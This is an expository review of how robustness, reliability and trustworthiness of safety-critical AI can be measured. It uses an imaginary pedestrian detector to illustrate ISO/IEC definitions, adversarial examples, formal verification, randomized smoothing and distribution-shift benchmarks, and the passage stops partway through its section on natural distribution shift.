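# Robustness, reliability and trustworthiness of safety-critical AI: what can and cannot be measured

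## What robustness, reliability and trustworthiness mean for safety-critical AI

An AI system is safety-critical if an error in its output can injure or kill someone. Developers have built such systems for driving, aviation, medicine and industrial control, and the people who buy or approve them want numerical evidence that they can rely on them. The most common evidence comes from experiments in which testers change the input somewhat, such as by adding noise or fog or rewording a question, and record how much the output or score changes. These experiments measure what is usually called robustness. Reliability usually refers to how often a system fails in service, which is the measure used in reliability engineering, the older discipline behind aircraft parts and reactor shutdown systems. People hope to infer trustworthiness from either measurement.

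A car might have a camera behind the windscreen and an emergency braking system. The camera sends 30 images a second to a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network draws a box around each thing it classifies as a pedestrian and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. If a box is in the car's path and its confidence stays above a threshold for long enough, separate, conventional software applies the brakes. This detector and all the figures given for it are imaginary, but its design is ordinary. It can miss a person, or it can detect one who isn't there, which is also dangerous because the car could come to a full stop on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

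### Five properties that come apart

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary numbered TS 5723, defines the words people use to praise a pedestrian detector. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values. For the detector, that could mean the share of pedestrians it finds in a set of labelled photographs. Suppose it finds 99 in 100 when all the photographs were taken on dry summer days, but only 70 in 100 on a foggy morning. The detector is accurate on the photographs but not robust, because robustness is the ability of a system to keep its level of performance when conditions vary. A claim of robustness is incomplete until someone specifies which performance and what range of conditions it covers.

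Suppose another detector finds 90 pedestrians in 100 on dry days, 89 in fog and 89 at dusk. Its detection rate barely changes, so it is robust over that range of conditions. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period or number of demands under stated conditions, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act or decide. This detector misses about one pedestrian in ten, which is too many to call it reliable. A robust detector can also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to images, such as a processor that overheats and restarts on long drives.

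A system can be reliable without being safe. In the ISO/IEC wording, a reliable item performs "as required", but the requirement itself may be inadequate. Suppose it reads "brake for any person standing or walking in the lane", and the detector meets it almost every time. The requirement doesn't cover a cyclist who has fallen and is lying on the road. Safety, in the same vocabulary, depends on whether the system leads to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment, so a system can meet a bad requirement for years while endangering people. A system can also be unreliable but fairly safe, such as a detector that often switches itself off in a car that then goes no faster than walking pace.

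The last example is a detector that happens never to endanger anyone on the roads where it runs. Its manufacturer kept no test records, replaces the network overnight without notice, and lets no outsider examine it. The detector may be safe, but nobody has grounds for thinking so. ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", with a note that verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. This detector isn't verifiable, so it doesn't meet the definition. It could also fail in other ways, since the vocabulary lists privacy, security, transparency and accountability as characteristics of trustworthiness, along with accuracy, robustness, reliability and safety. Which of them matter depends on the context, and the definition gives no rule for combining them.

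In ordinary use, a trustworthy system deserves to be relied on for a given purpose. This is a little more demanding than verifiably meeting expectations, because a system can meet a buyer's low expectations without deserving to be relied on. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, instead treat trustworthiness as the probability that a system has certain established properties, such as robustness and reliability, which makes it a number by definition. Philosophers dispute whether a machine is the kind of thing one can trust.

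### Why a learned model is harder to check than ordinary software

The brake controller in the example is conventional software. An engineer decided that it should act when the estimated time to collision falls below, say, 1.5 seconds, wrote down that rule, and wrote code to implement it. A reviewer can compare the code with the rule, and a tester can check what the controller does at 1.4 and 1.6 seconds.

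The developers collected photographs in which people had marked the pedestrians, and a training algorithm adjusted the network's weights until its boxes more or less agreed with the marks. Nobody specified what a pedestrian looks like as a pattern of two million pixels, and probably nobody could. Awadid and Robert describe machine learning as a way for computers to make decisions without explicit programming, and they add that a formal proof of robustness may not be possible for some models because they are too complex or because no formal specification exists. The marked photographs serve as a specification, but they are only a sample, so they can't settle the right answer for a scene that nobody photographed.

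Correctness on new inputs is therefore statistical. Developers hold back some of the photographs as a test set, and if the network errs on 1 per cent of them, they infer that it will err on about 1 per cent of new images. The inference is sound if the test set is large enough and the new images come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning the same mix of streets, weather, cameras and people. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), the quality standard for AI systems numbered 25059, defines functional correctness as the degree to which a system gives correct results with the needed precision. It adds that machine learning systems do not usually provide functional correctness in all circumstances, because users must expect a certain error rate. A missed pedestrian may fall within the error rate accepted in advance and may correspond to no identifiable fault in the network, unlike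 a wrong output from the brake controller, which is a defect that developers can find in the code.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. When the distribution shifts, the test error is no longer a sound basis for predicting the model's error in use. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan start from this pattern, in which models with impressive accuracy under training conditions fail in unexpected ways in real settings.

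### Robust in what, against what

To call a detector "robust" without further detail is to leave the sentence unfinished. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, takes up a definition by the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote that makes the missing parts explicit. Robustness, on their account, is the "relative stability" of a target with respect to specific interventions on a modifier. The target is whatever should stay put. The modifier is whatever somebody or something changes. Both slots need filling, and very different fillings go by the same name:

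| Case | Modifier, and the intervention on it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The pixel values of one image; random sensor noise of a stated strength | The detector's output for that image |
| Adversarial change | The same pixel values, or the scene itself; an attacker searches for the small change, such as a sticker, that does most damage | The correctness of the output for that image |
| New hospital | The source of the data; a diagnostic model moves from the hospitals that supplied its training data to one with other scanners and other patients | The model's average accuracy over patients |
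| Changed user behaviour | The mix of cases the model meets; people adapt to the model once it is in service | The model's average performance after they have adapted |

Hornischer's example of changed behaviour is bank applicants altering their details to suit the model that scores them. Something similar could happen with the pedestrian detector if drivers come to rely on the braking, watch the road less and leave the detector more of the late, difficult cases.

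The targets for noise and adversarial change apply to individual images, so one can check them image by image. The target for the new hospital is an average over a population, so one patient's result cannot confirm or refute it. A model can do well on one row of the table and badly on another.

Testing the claim requires two more choices. The first is the domain of the modifier, or how far the condition may change (fog down to 50 metres' visibility, for example). The second is the tolerance, or how much the target may change while the system still counts as robust. Let T be the target in the original condition, T(m) the target when the modifier is set to m, D the permitted range of m, and α the tolerance. The system is robust when the distance between T and T(m) is at most α for every m in D. If the distance exceeds α at even one value of m in D, the system is not robust, however rarely that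 value occurs on the road. The formula compares the target only with its original value, which is why the detector that finds 90 people in 100 passes easily.

### The wording of the standards

The standards bodies define robustness in simpler language, but not quite consistently. ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines it as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". According to a source note, this definition comes from an earlier AI vocabulary, with "any" changed to "a variety of". ISO/IEC 25059 keeps the stronger wording, defining robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances". Taken literally, that phrase describes no system anyone has built, because it covers every possible condition, including mud on a camera lens. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2025), the draft second edition of 25059, keeps the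 phrase.

Both editions of ISO/IEC 25059 make robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability. The draft lists it with faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability, and treats safety as a separate characteristic with its own parts. A good robustness result therefore supports only part of a reliability claim, and the other parts still have to be shown. *Robustness*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed, Escobar and colleagues, instead treats the two as separate properties at the same level, with robustness covering behaviour under harsh or abnormal conditions and reliability covering wear and failure in normal operation. The ISO/IEC arrangement fits the engineering definition better, because that definition describes reliability "under stated conditions", which can include harsh ones.

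The 24029 series of standards on neural networks also defines narrower properties. A perturbation is a specified change to an input or to the operating conditions, such as noise, fog, a paraphrase or a failed tool. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), part 2 of the series, defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a draft of part 3, includes changes in the model's confidence under sensitivity. In fog, a detector can therefore be stable, because it still draws a box around a pedestrian, even though its confidence has fallen from 0.95 to 0.55 and slightly more fog would make it miss the pedestrian.

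Neither definition mentions correctness, so a detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly stable. Sensitivity can also be desirable. A distant child stepping out from between parked cars changes only a small patch of the image, and the output should change too. A 2022 draft of part 2 explained this well, describing stability as not responding when the change is noise and sensitivity as responding when the change is informative. The published note on sensitivity reverses this by describing a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its output when the change is informative, which contradicts the definition just above it.

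### Operational domain and operational profile

ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which a network operates. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. For the detector, it might be paved roads, by day or night, at speeds up to 80 km/h, in rain but not snow.

The draft of part 3 uses this boundary to distinguish in-domain from out-of-domain robustness. Its example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter, a cheap microphone or a rare loanword tests in-domain robustness, since these occur within the intended use. Austrian German tests out-of-domain robustness. The maker did not design the recogniser for it, but users may want to know how it performs. ISO/IEC counts adversarial inputs as in-domain. For the pedestrian detector, heavy rain is in-domain and snow is out-of-domain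 because the maker defined the domain that way. A second maker could include snow, run the same test on the same network, and have to report the bad result as in-domain, so defining the domain narrowly makes the in-domain figures look better.

The operational profile is how often each kind of input or condition occurs in actual use. Two cars can share a domain and have quite different profiles. Suppose the braking system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 by day, 1 in 1,000 on dry nights and 1 in 100 on wet nights. The overall chance of failure on a demand is the average of these, weighted by the profile:

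- A family car meets 80 per cent of its demands by day, 15 per cent on dry nights and 5 per cent on wet ones. That gives 0.00008 + 0.00015 + 0.0005 = 0.00073, or about 1 in 1,400.
- A night delivery van, with shares of 20, 50 and 30 per cent, gets 0.00002 + 0.0005 + 0.003 = 0.00352, or about 1 in 280.

The van's figure is nearly five times worse than the family car's, although both use the same network and neither has left the domain. Wet nights account for one in twenty of the family car's demands but about two thirds of its failures. ISO/IEC gives a similar example of a recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women, whose observed performance can change when 80 per cent of the speakers are men. The draft classes this as an out-of-domain matter, although all those speakers are in the domain. It seems cleaner to call it a change of profile within the same domain.

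A profile also requires a decision about what counts as a demand, such as a single image or a whole encounter with a pedestrian. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of single images, and the brakes fail only when it misses the same person in 30 consecutive images. These misses are not independent, because a dark coat against a dark hedge can make the detector miss the person in all 30. The failure rate per encounter could therefore be as high as one in ten, whereas independent misses would make it one in 10³⁰. False alarms need a different unit, such as unwanted stops per thousand kilometres. ISO/IEC allows reliability claims to use time, operating cycles or distance, provided the unit is clearly stated.

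In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say that any reliability claim should include a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope (including the distribution of inputs) and documented evidence. They argue that benchmark accuracy doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't measure the probability of correct performance over repeated operational demands.

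### What a number is a number of

Imagine that the detector's data sheet carries the line "robustness: 99 per cent". It could mean at least four things.

- For 99 per cent of the test images, no change to the pixels within a stated size makes the detector lose the pedestrian. This is a figure for worst-case robustness, in which no change within a stated size alters the output wrongly.
- A change drawn at random from a stated distribution of noise leaves the output correct with probability 0.99. This is probabilistic robustness.
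- In fog the detector finds 99 per cent as many pedestrians as it finds in clear weather.
- When testers compare clean images with perturbed copies, the output is the same in 99 per cent of pairs, right or wrong. This is stability.

The failure probability per demand is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from its operational profile. If the demand is somebody stepping into the road, the share of occasions on which the car stops is one minus that probability. The 99 per cent figure is not this share on any of these readings. A share of 99 per cent would be alarming, because the car would fail to stop one time in a hundred.

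A team can produce any of the four figures from stored images, whereas real demands are rare and dangerous to stage. The robustness figure therefore often serves as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of another that is harder to measure, and someone then has to argue that the two are connected. That argument usually belongs in an assurance case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Pan and colleagues describe a version of it for reliability and warn that its evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change. What an assurance case can establish depends on which of these properties can be expressed as a number, and on whether that number is a count of images, random changes, kilometres or people in the road. It is unclear whether trustworthiness can be expressed as a number.

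## Worst-case robustness to small input changes

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) described how to make an image classifier wrong by changing its input too slightly for a person to notice. The researchers searched for these changes by using the network's weights to work out which pixels to alter. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. For the pedestrian detector, one might be a photograph of somebody standing in the lane, with each pixel made slightly lighter or darker, in which the network fails to detect the person.

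Worst-case robustness does not hold if there is a single such image within the stated distance, even if trillions of others are harmless. The property is attractive because whoever proves it need not guess which changes within that distance will occur on the road.

### The smallest harmful change

This property has an exact definition and is usually called local robustness. Let f be the classifier, x an input and y the correct answer for x. Then f is locally robust at x with radius ε if f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x. If r is the distance from x to the nearest input that f does not classify as y, then f is robust at x for any radius smaller than r but not for larger ones.

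The two most common distances in the literature are L∞ and L2, both computed on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single value, so a radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by eight steps gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 distance of 0.5 could come from changing one value by half its range or all 3,072 by about two steps each.

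A network with two neurons, small enough to work through by hand, takes a single input x, which starts at 0. One neuron computes a = max(0, x), the other computes b = max(0, −x), and the output score is s = 1.5 − a − b. A positive score means "pedestrian", which is the right answer. Since a + b is the absolute value of x, the score reaches zero at x = 1.5 and x = −1.5, so r is 1.5.

In a real network nobody can read r off like this, so people have to bound it from above and below. If an attack on the small network finds a wrong answer at x = 1.8, then r is at most 1.8. If a proof rules out wrong answers for every x up to 0.75 in size, then r is at least 0.75, and its true value could lie anywhere between 0.75 and 1.8. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field's methods into adversarial testing, which gives upper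 bounds, and formal verification, which gives lower bounds.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random image within the radius, computes how to change each pixel to make the correct answer less likely, and takes a small step in that direction. If the step goes outside the radius, the attack moves the image back to the edge. It repeats this for perhaps a hundred steps and then restarts from another random image. The attack tests only a tiny fraction of the images within the radius, however many times the tester restarts it.

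A yearly contest for verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute such properties, shows how much an attack can miss. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 tasks, some of which contain hidden adversarial examples that projected gradient descent has trouble finding. A deliberately simple entrant that searched only with projected gradient descent found none, while the contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

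*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, a defence can round every pixel before the network sees it. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect, so the attack gets no direction to follow, although small changes that cause wrong answers still exist. The researchers replaced such steps with smooth approximations when computing the direction, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

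Carlini and colleagues followed in 2019 with a checklist for testing defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it as advising testers to adapt the attack to the defence, use several different attacks, and check that each has converged. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry still broke thirteen more defences, whose developers had tried to test them against adapted attacks. The same year, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models and measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one.

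AutoAttack is now the usual test. RobustBench, the leaderboard from which *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its models, uses it to rank 98 models on one task alone. AutoAttack has made reported robustness figures less inflated, but they are still upper bounds, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) warn in *LipNeXt* that models that look robust today may fail against stronger attacks.

### Proof by bounding and splitting

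Formal verification replaces the search with a calculation that covers every input in the region at once. For the earlier two-neuron network, the goal is to prove that the score stays positive for every x between −1 and 1.

1. Bound each neuron separately. Over this range a lies between 0 and 1, and so does b. The score is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This settles nothing, because the calculation let a and b both equal 1, which would need x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.
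2. Split into cases. If x is 0 or more, then b = 0 and a is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b is at most 1, and the score is again at least 0.5. Every x falls into one of the cases, so the proof is complete.

If the constant were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the lower bound for the case with positive x would be −0.2. The input x = 1 produces that score, so the verifier would return it as a counterexample. Given unlimited time, a method that keeps splitting ends with either a proof or a counterexample. But it can take too long, because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, and 300 such neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

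Better bounds reduce the need to split into cases. Between −1 and 1, a is at most the straight line (1 + x)/2, and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives a + b ≤ 1, which proves the result without any splitting. α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds of this kind through a network layer by layer on a graphics processor, and splits into cases where the bounds are still too loose.

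### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

The early test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to choose its turn advisories, each with 300 neurons and five inputs describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when necessary, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" never exceeds a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Engineers could state such requirements over whole ranges of distance and speed, but nobody knows how to do the same for the pixels of an image.

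The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property, and three verifiers solved them all. The property holds in 139 cases, and the verifiers found a counterexample in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) wrote in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that verifiers could handle either few neurons or few changing inputs. Verifiers in the contest have since passed that limit. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for the contest's largest network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These properties cover changes ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN also proved 66 of 72 properties of a cut-down object detector.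 Those properties required at least one box to keep the same object label with enough confidence. This requirement is close to the pedestrian detector's, but the images were only 52 by 52 pixels.

Other architectures are harder to verify. The contest's vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties for input changes of 1/255. On three traffic-sign recognisers with simplified weights, no verifier proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

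Verifiers also have bugs. The contest's organisers marked 94 answers from one established tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties in the transformer task set, far more than any rival. The set's proposers had removed most images with findable adversarial examples, and they caution that it may not expose a faulty verifier. Even a sound proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer in the car rounds numbers. ISO's draft standard on statistical methods recommends retesting a network when it moves to hardware with different arithmetic, because its robustness can change. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

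### Randomized smoothing

A different approach, randomized smoothing, turns the classifier into one that is easier to prove things about. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input can't change the result, because it shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly.

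Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out in 2019 how large a shift the vote survives. Let pA be the probability of the top answer among the noisy copies and pB that of the runner-up. The result holds for every change within an L2 distance of

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two points are 2.326 and −2.326, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. When pB = 1 − pA, the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(pA), the version that Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use.

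Nobody knows pA exactly, so testers estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated confidence, which was 99.9 per cent in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, the lower limit on pA is about 0.9993, which gives a radius of at most 1.6 when σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in a thousand classes, their baseline certifies 34.8 per cent of images at radius 1.5 but, because of this limit, none at radius 2. Doubling the noise raises the share certified at radius 2 to 24 per cent but cuts accuracy on unchanged images from 74.4 to 56 per cent.

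Sun and colleagues reduce this trade-off by using a second smoothed network to set σ for each image. They prove that the guarantee still holds as long as σ stays constant throughout the certified region. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Certifying one small image with 10,000 copies takes about 14 seconds on a single graphics card, while the car's camera delivers 30 images a second. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, which decides by a vote over the copies, so it does not cover the plain detector if a manufacturer installs that instead.

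### Slopes, proved and estimated

If a network's output can never change faster than a known rate, overturning a confident answer takes a large change to the input. The smallest such rate is called the Lipschitz constant, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a direct measure of sensitivity. For a two-way decision with score s and a rate of at most K, no input change smaller than |s|/K can alter the answer. With more classes, s becomes the margin, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines as the top score's lead over the next highest. For L2 distances, the limit is then the margin divided by (√2·K), because a change can lower one score while raising the other.

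Computing K exactly is hard, but multiplying the layers' separate limits gives an upper bound. Each layer of the two-neuron network stretches distances by at most √2, so the product is 2 and the certified radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The true slope is never steeper than 1, so the true radius is 1.5, twice the certified one. In a deep network the certified radius can shrink to almost nothing. Hu and colleagues avoid this by building networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect without stretching, so the product stays at 1. They scaled this design to two billion parameters, and computing its certificate takes one run of the network.

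For ordinary networks, which lack that structure, researchers sometimes estimate the slope instead. Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed the best-known estimate, the CLEVER score, in 2018. Their method samples random points around the input in batches, computes the slope at each point, and keeps the steepest value in each batch. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives the family of curves these values should follow, and the method fits one to them. The upper end of the fitted curve is the estimate of the steepest slope nearby, and dividing the margin by it gives an estimate of r.

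This estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Suppose the two-neuron network also had a narrow trench between x = 0.40 and x = 0.41 where the score drops below zero. A hundred random points between −1 and 1 would all miss it about three times in five, and the estimate would stay at 1.5 when the true value was close to 0.4. With thousands of input dimensions, the samples cover the space far more sparsely. Ian Goodfellow showed in 2018 that the estimates are much too high for networks whose gradients hide their weaknesses, such as those that round their inputs. If two similar models are sampled in the same way, the errors may be similar enough for the estimates to rank them, but an estimate of 0.3 does not establish that 0.3 is a safe distance.

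### The accuracy figures so far

Researchers usually report the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that pass the robustness check. CIFAR-10, the most common test set, consists of small photographs in ten classes.

| Test set | Distance and radius | Evidence | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and passing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack finds nothing | about 94% | about 74% | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 |
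| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Proof by bounding and splitting | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | Proof by bounding and splitting | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 (0.42) | Proof from slope | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | Proof from slope | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Proof from slope | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
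| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Smoothing, 99.9% confidence | 74.4% | 52.4% | Sun and colleagues |

The top two rows use the same test set, distance measure and radius, but differ by almost 40 points. Some of that gap may come from undiscovered adversarial examples. Some comes from comparing different networks, because training a network so that proofs succeed lowers its ordinary accuracy.

When a verifier runs out of time on some images, it can be unclear which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues tested two versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier at a perturbation size of 2/255, allowing up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image. For the standard version, the verifier proved 66.0 per cent of images robust and ran out of time on 6.6 per cent. For a wider version, it proved 60.3 per cent robust and ran out of time on 14.3 per cent. The true figure is therefore between 66.0 and 72.6 per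 cent for the standard network and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent for the wider one, and these ranges overlap.

### Who chooses the distance and the radius

The person doing the assessment chooses the distance measure and the radius, often by custom. RobustBench uses an L∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Hu and colleagues report ImageNet results at 36/255 because that radius is usual in slope-based work, and at 1 because that is usual in work on smoothing. Using the same radii makes models comparable, but these radii are not derived from conditions in traffic or medicine. The ISO draft requires the developer to describe the type, variability and intensity of the expected changes at the start of a project and to justify the thresholds.

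Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a road scene has changed. A simple model of fog blends each pixel with grey. If a dark coat has brightness 0.1, the fog has brightness 0.8 and the blend is 30 per cent fog, the coat's pixels rise by 0.21, or about 54 brightness steps, so a certificate for eight steps doesn't cover the change. When a pedestrian turns their head, many pixels change by even more as patches of hair replace patches of skin, although it is the same person in the same place. A radius large enough to include such cases also includes changes that a network should not learn to ignore. For example, altering a patch of three by three colour pixels by 0.3 is an L2 distance of only 1.56, and at long range that patch could be a child's head.

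Verifiers can handle more meaningful changes, but so far only when the changes are tiny or another model generates them. One set of contest tasks concerns a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. The counterexamples may not match the view from any real camera position, because the tasks let each pixel vary independently within the range that the movement produces. Another set uses a generative network to slant handwritten digits, and six verifiers solved all 72 of its tasks. A proof on these tasks covers only the images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that real slanted digits are among them.

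### The next image

Each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one input. The next frame from the car's camera differs from every test photograph by far more than 8/255, so it lies outside all the checked regions. Developers can't close this gap by requiring the same radius around every possible image, because a classifier that met the requirement would have to give every image the same answer. If 66 per cent of test images are provably robust, about 66 per cent of new ones should be too, but this is a statistical estimate. Like ordinary test accuracy, it can fail under a distribution shift, despite the proofs. The percentage also doesn't measure the chance that a random change causes an error, which can be tiny even where an adversarial example exists.

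Slope-based networks can produce a certificate for each new image as it arrives. But local robustness, by definition, also requires the network's answer to be correct, which can't be checked on the road because the images come without labels. The certificate then shows only that the answer is stable. If the detector has missed a person in the lane, the certificate guarantees that it would still miss them under any change within the radius.

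## Measured drops in performance under noise, weather and new data

Fog changes an image by far more than the usual certified radius, so testers rarely try to prove anything about its effect on a model. They run the model on normal images, run it again on foggy ones, and report how much worse it did. This is the most common robustness test, and it works for any change that someone can simulate or record. ISO's draft standard on statistical methods suggests testing changes such as power-line noise in heart recordings, accents in speech and ageing sensors.

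### Drops and what remains

Suppose model A gets 95 per cent of clear images right and 85 per cent of foggy ones, while model B gets 70 and 63. A's accuracy in fog is 22 points higher, so pedestrians should prefer it, but B looks better on three measures of the drop. B loses 7 points and A loses 10. B keeps 90 per cent of its clear-image accuracy and A keeps 89.5. A's error rate triples from 5 to 15 per cent, while B's rises by less than a quarter, from 30 to 37.

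The difference and the ratio can also rank A and B differently. If B scored 62 in fog instead of 63, it would still lose fewer points than A (8 against 10) but would keep 88.6 per cent of its accuracy, less than A keeps.

The ISO draft uses the difference between the two accuracies and treats a system with a smaller drop as more robust, so it would rank system B above system A. A drop is hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes both accuracies.

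### ImageNet-C and its average

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, whose corruptions researchers still use. It applies 15 artificial corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs, including several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, making 75 altered versions of the test set. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network performs on kinds of changes it was not trained on.

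Some corruptions are harder than others, so raw error rates are difficult to compare. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and express the result as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100 on every corruption, and a network that makes half as many errors scores 50. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error.

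ResNet-50, a later network, scored better, at 76.7, but it also made fewer errors on clean images, 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before comparing, they found almost no improvement in robustness from AlexNet to the ResNet family.

The average also hides differences between corruptions. ResNet-18 scores better than VGG-19 overall (84.7 to 88.9, where lower is better) but worse in fog (78 to 75). About a third of its overall lead comes from pixelation, which may hardly matter to a car with a decent camera. The benchmark weights all 15 corruptions equally, so frosted glass counts as much as fog. Weighting them by a car's operational profile could reverse the ranking.

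### New photographs of the same things

In a natural distribution shift, testers collect new images instead of altering existing ones, and the new images differ from the old in ways that nobody has specified. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to keep these differences as small as possible by repeating the procedures that had produced the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given class, and sampled 10,000 of the selected images.

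Accuracy still fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The models' ranking barely changed. A straight line fitted the ImageNet results well, with the new accuracy equal to about 1.11 times the old accuracy, minus 20.2 points.

The size of the drop depended heavily on how the researchers used the share of workers who had picked each candidate photograph. When they matched these shares to those of the original test set, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When they took photographs that at least 70 per cent of workers had picked, it fell by 3.2 points. With the most frequently picked photographs, it rose by 2.1 points. All three sets came from the same pool and the researchers had checked the labels by hand, so the selection method moved the result by about 14 points.

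*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then traced most of the 11.7-point drop it measured to the matching. Ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photograph is, so some hard photographs pass for easier ones by chance. Measuring the shares again and correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of the drop unexplained, give or take 1.5.

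### Whether artificial corruption predicts natural shift

Natural test sets are expensive to build, so testers often use artificial corruptions as a proxy, including in tests on traffic signs and faces (*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, 2021). *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) checked this proxy on 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions.

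They first had to separate robustness from general competence, because a better model tends to do better on everything. From 78 ordinary models they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that curve. As a rough example, by Recht's straight line a model that gets 75 per cent on the old photographs should get about 63 per cent on the new ones, so if it gets 65, its effective robustness is 2 points.

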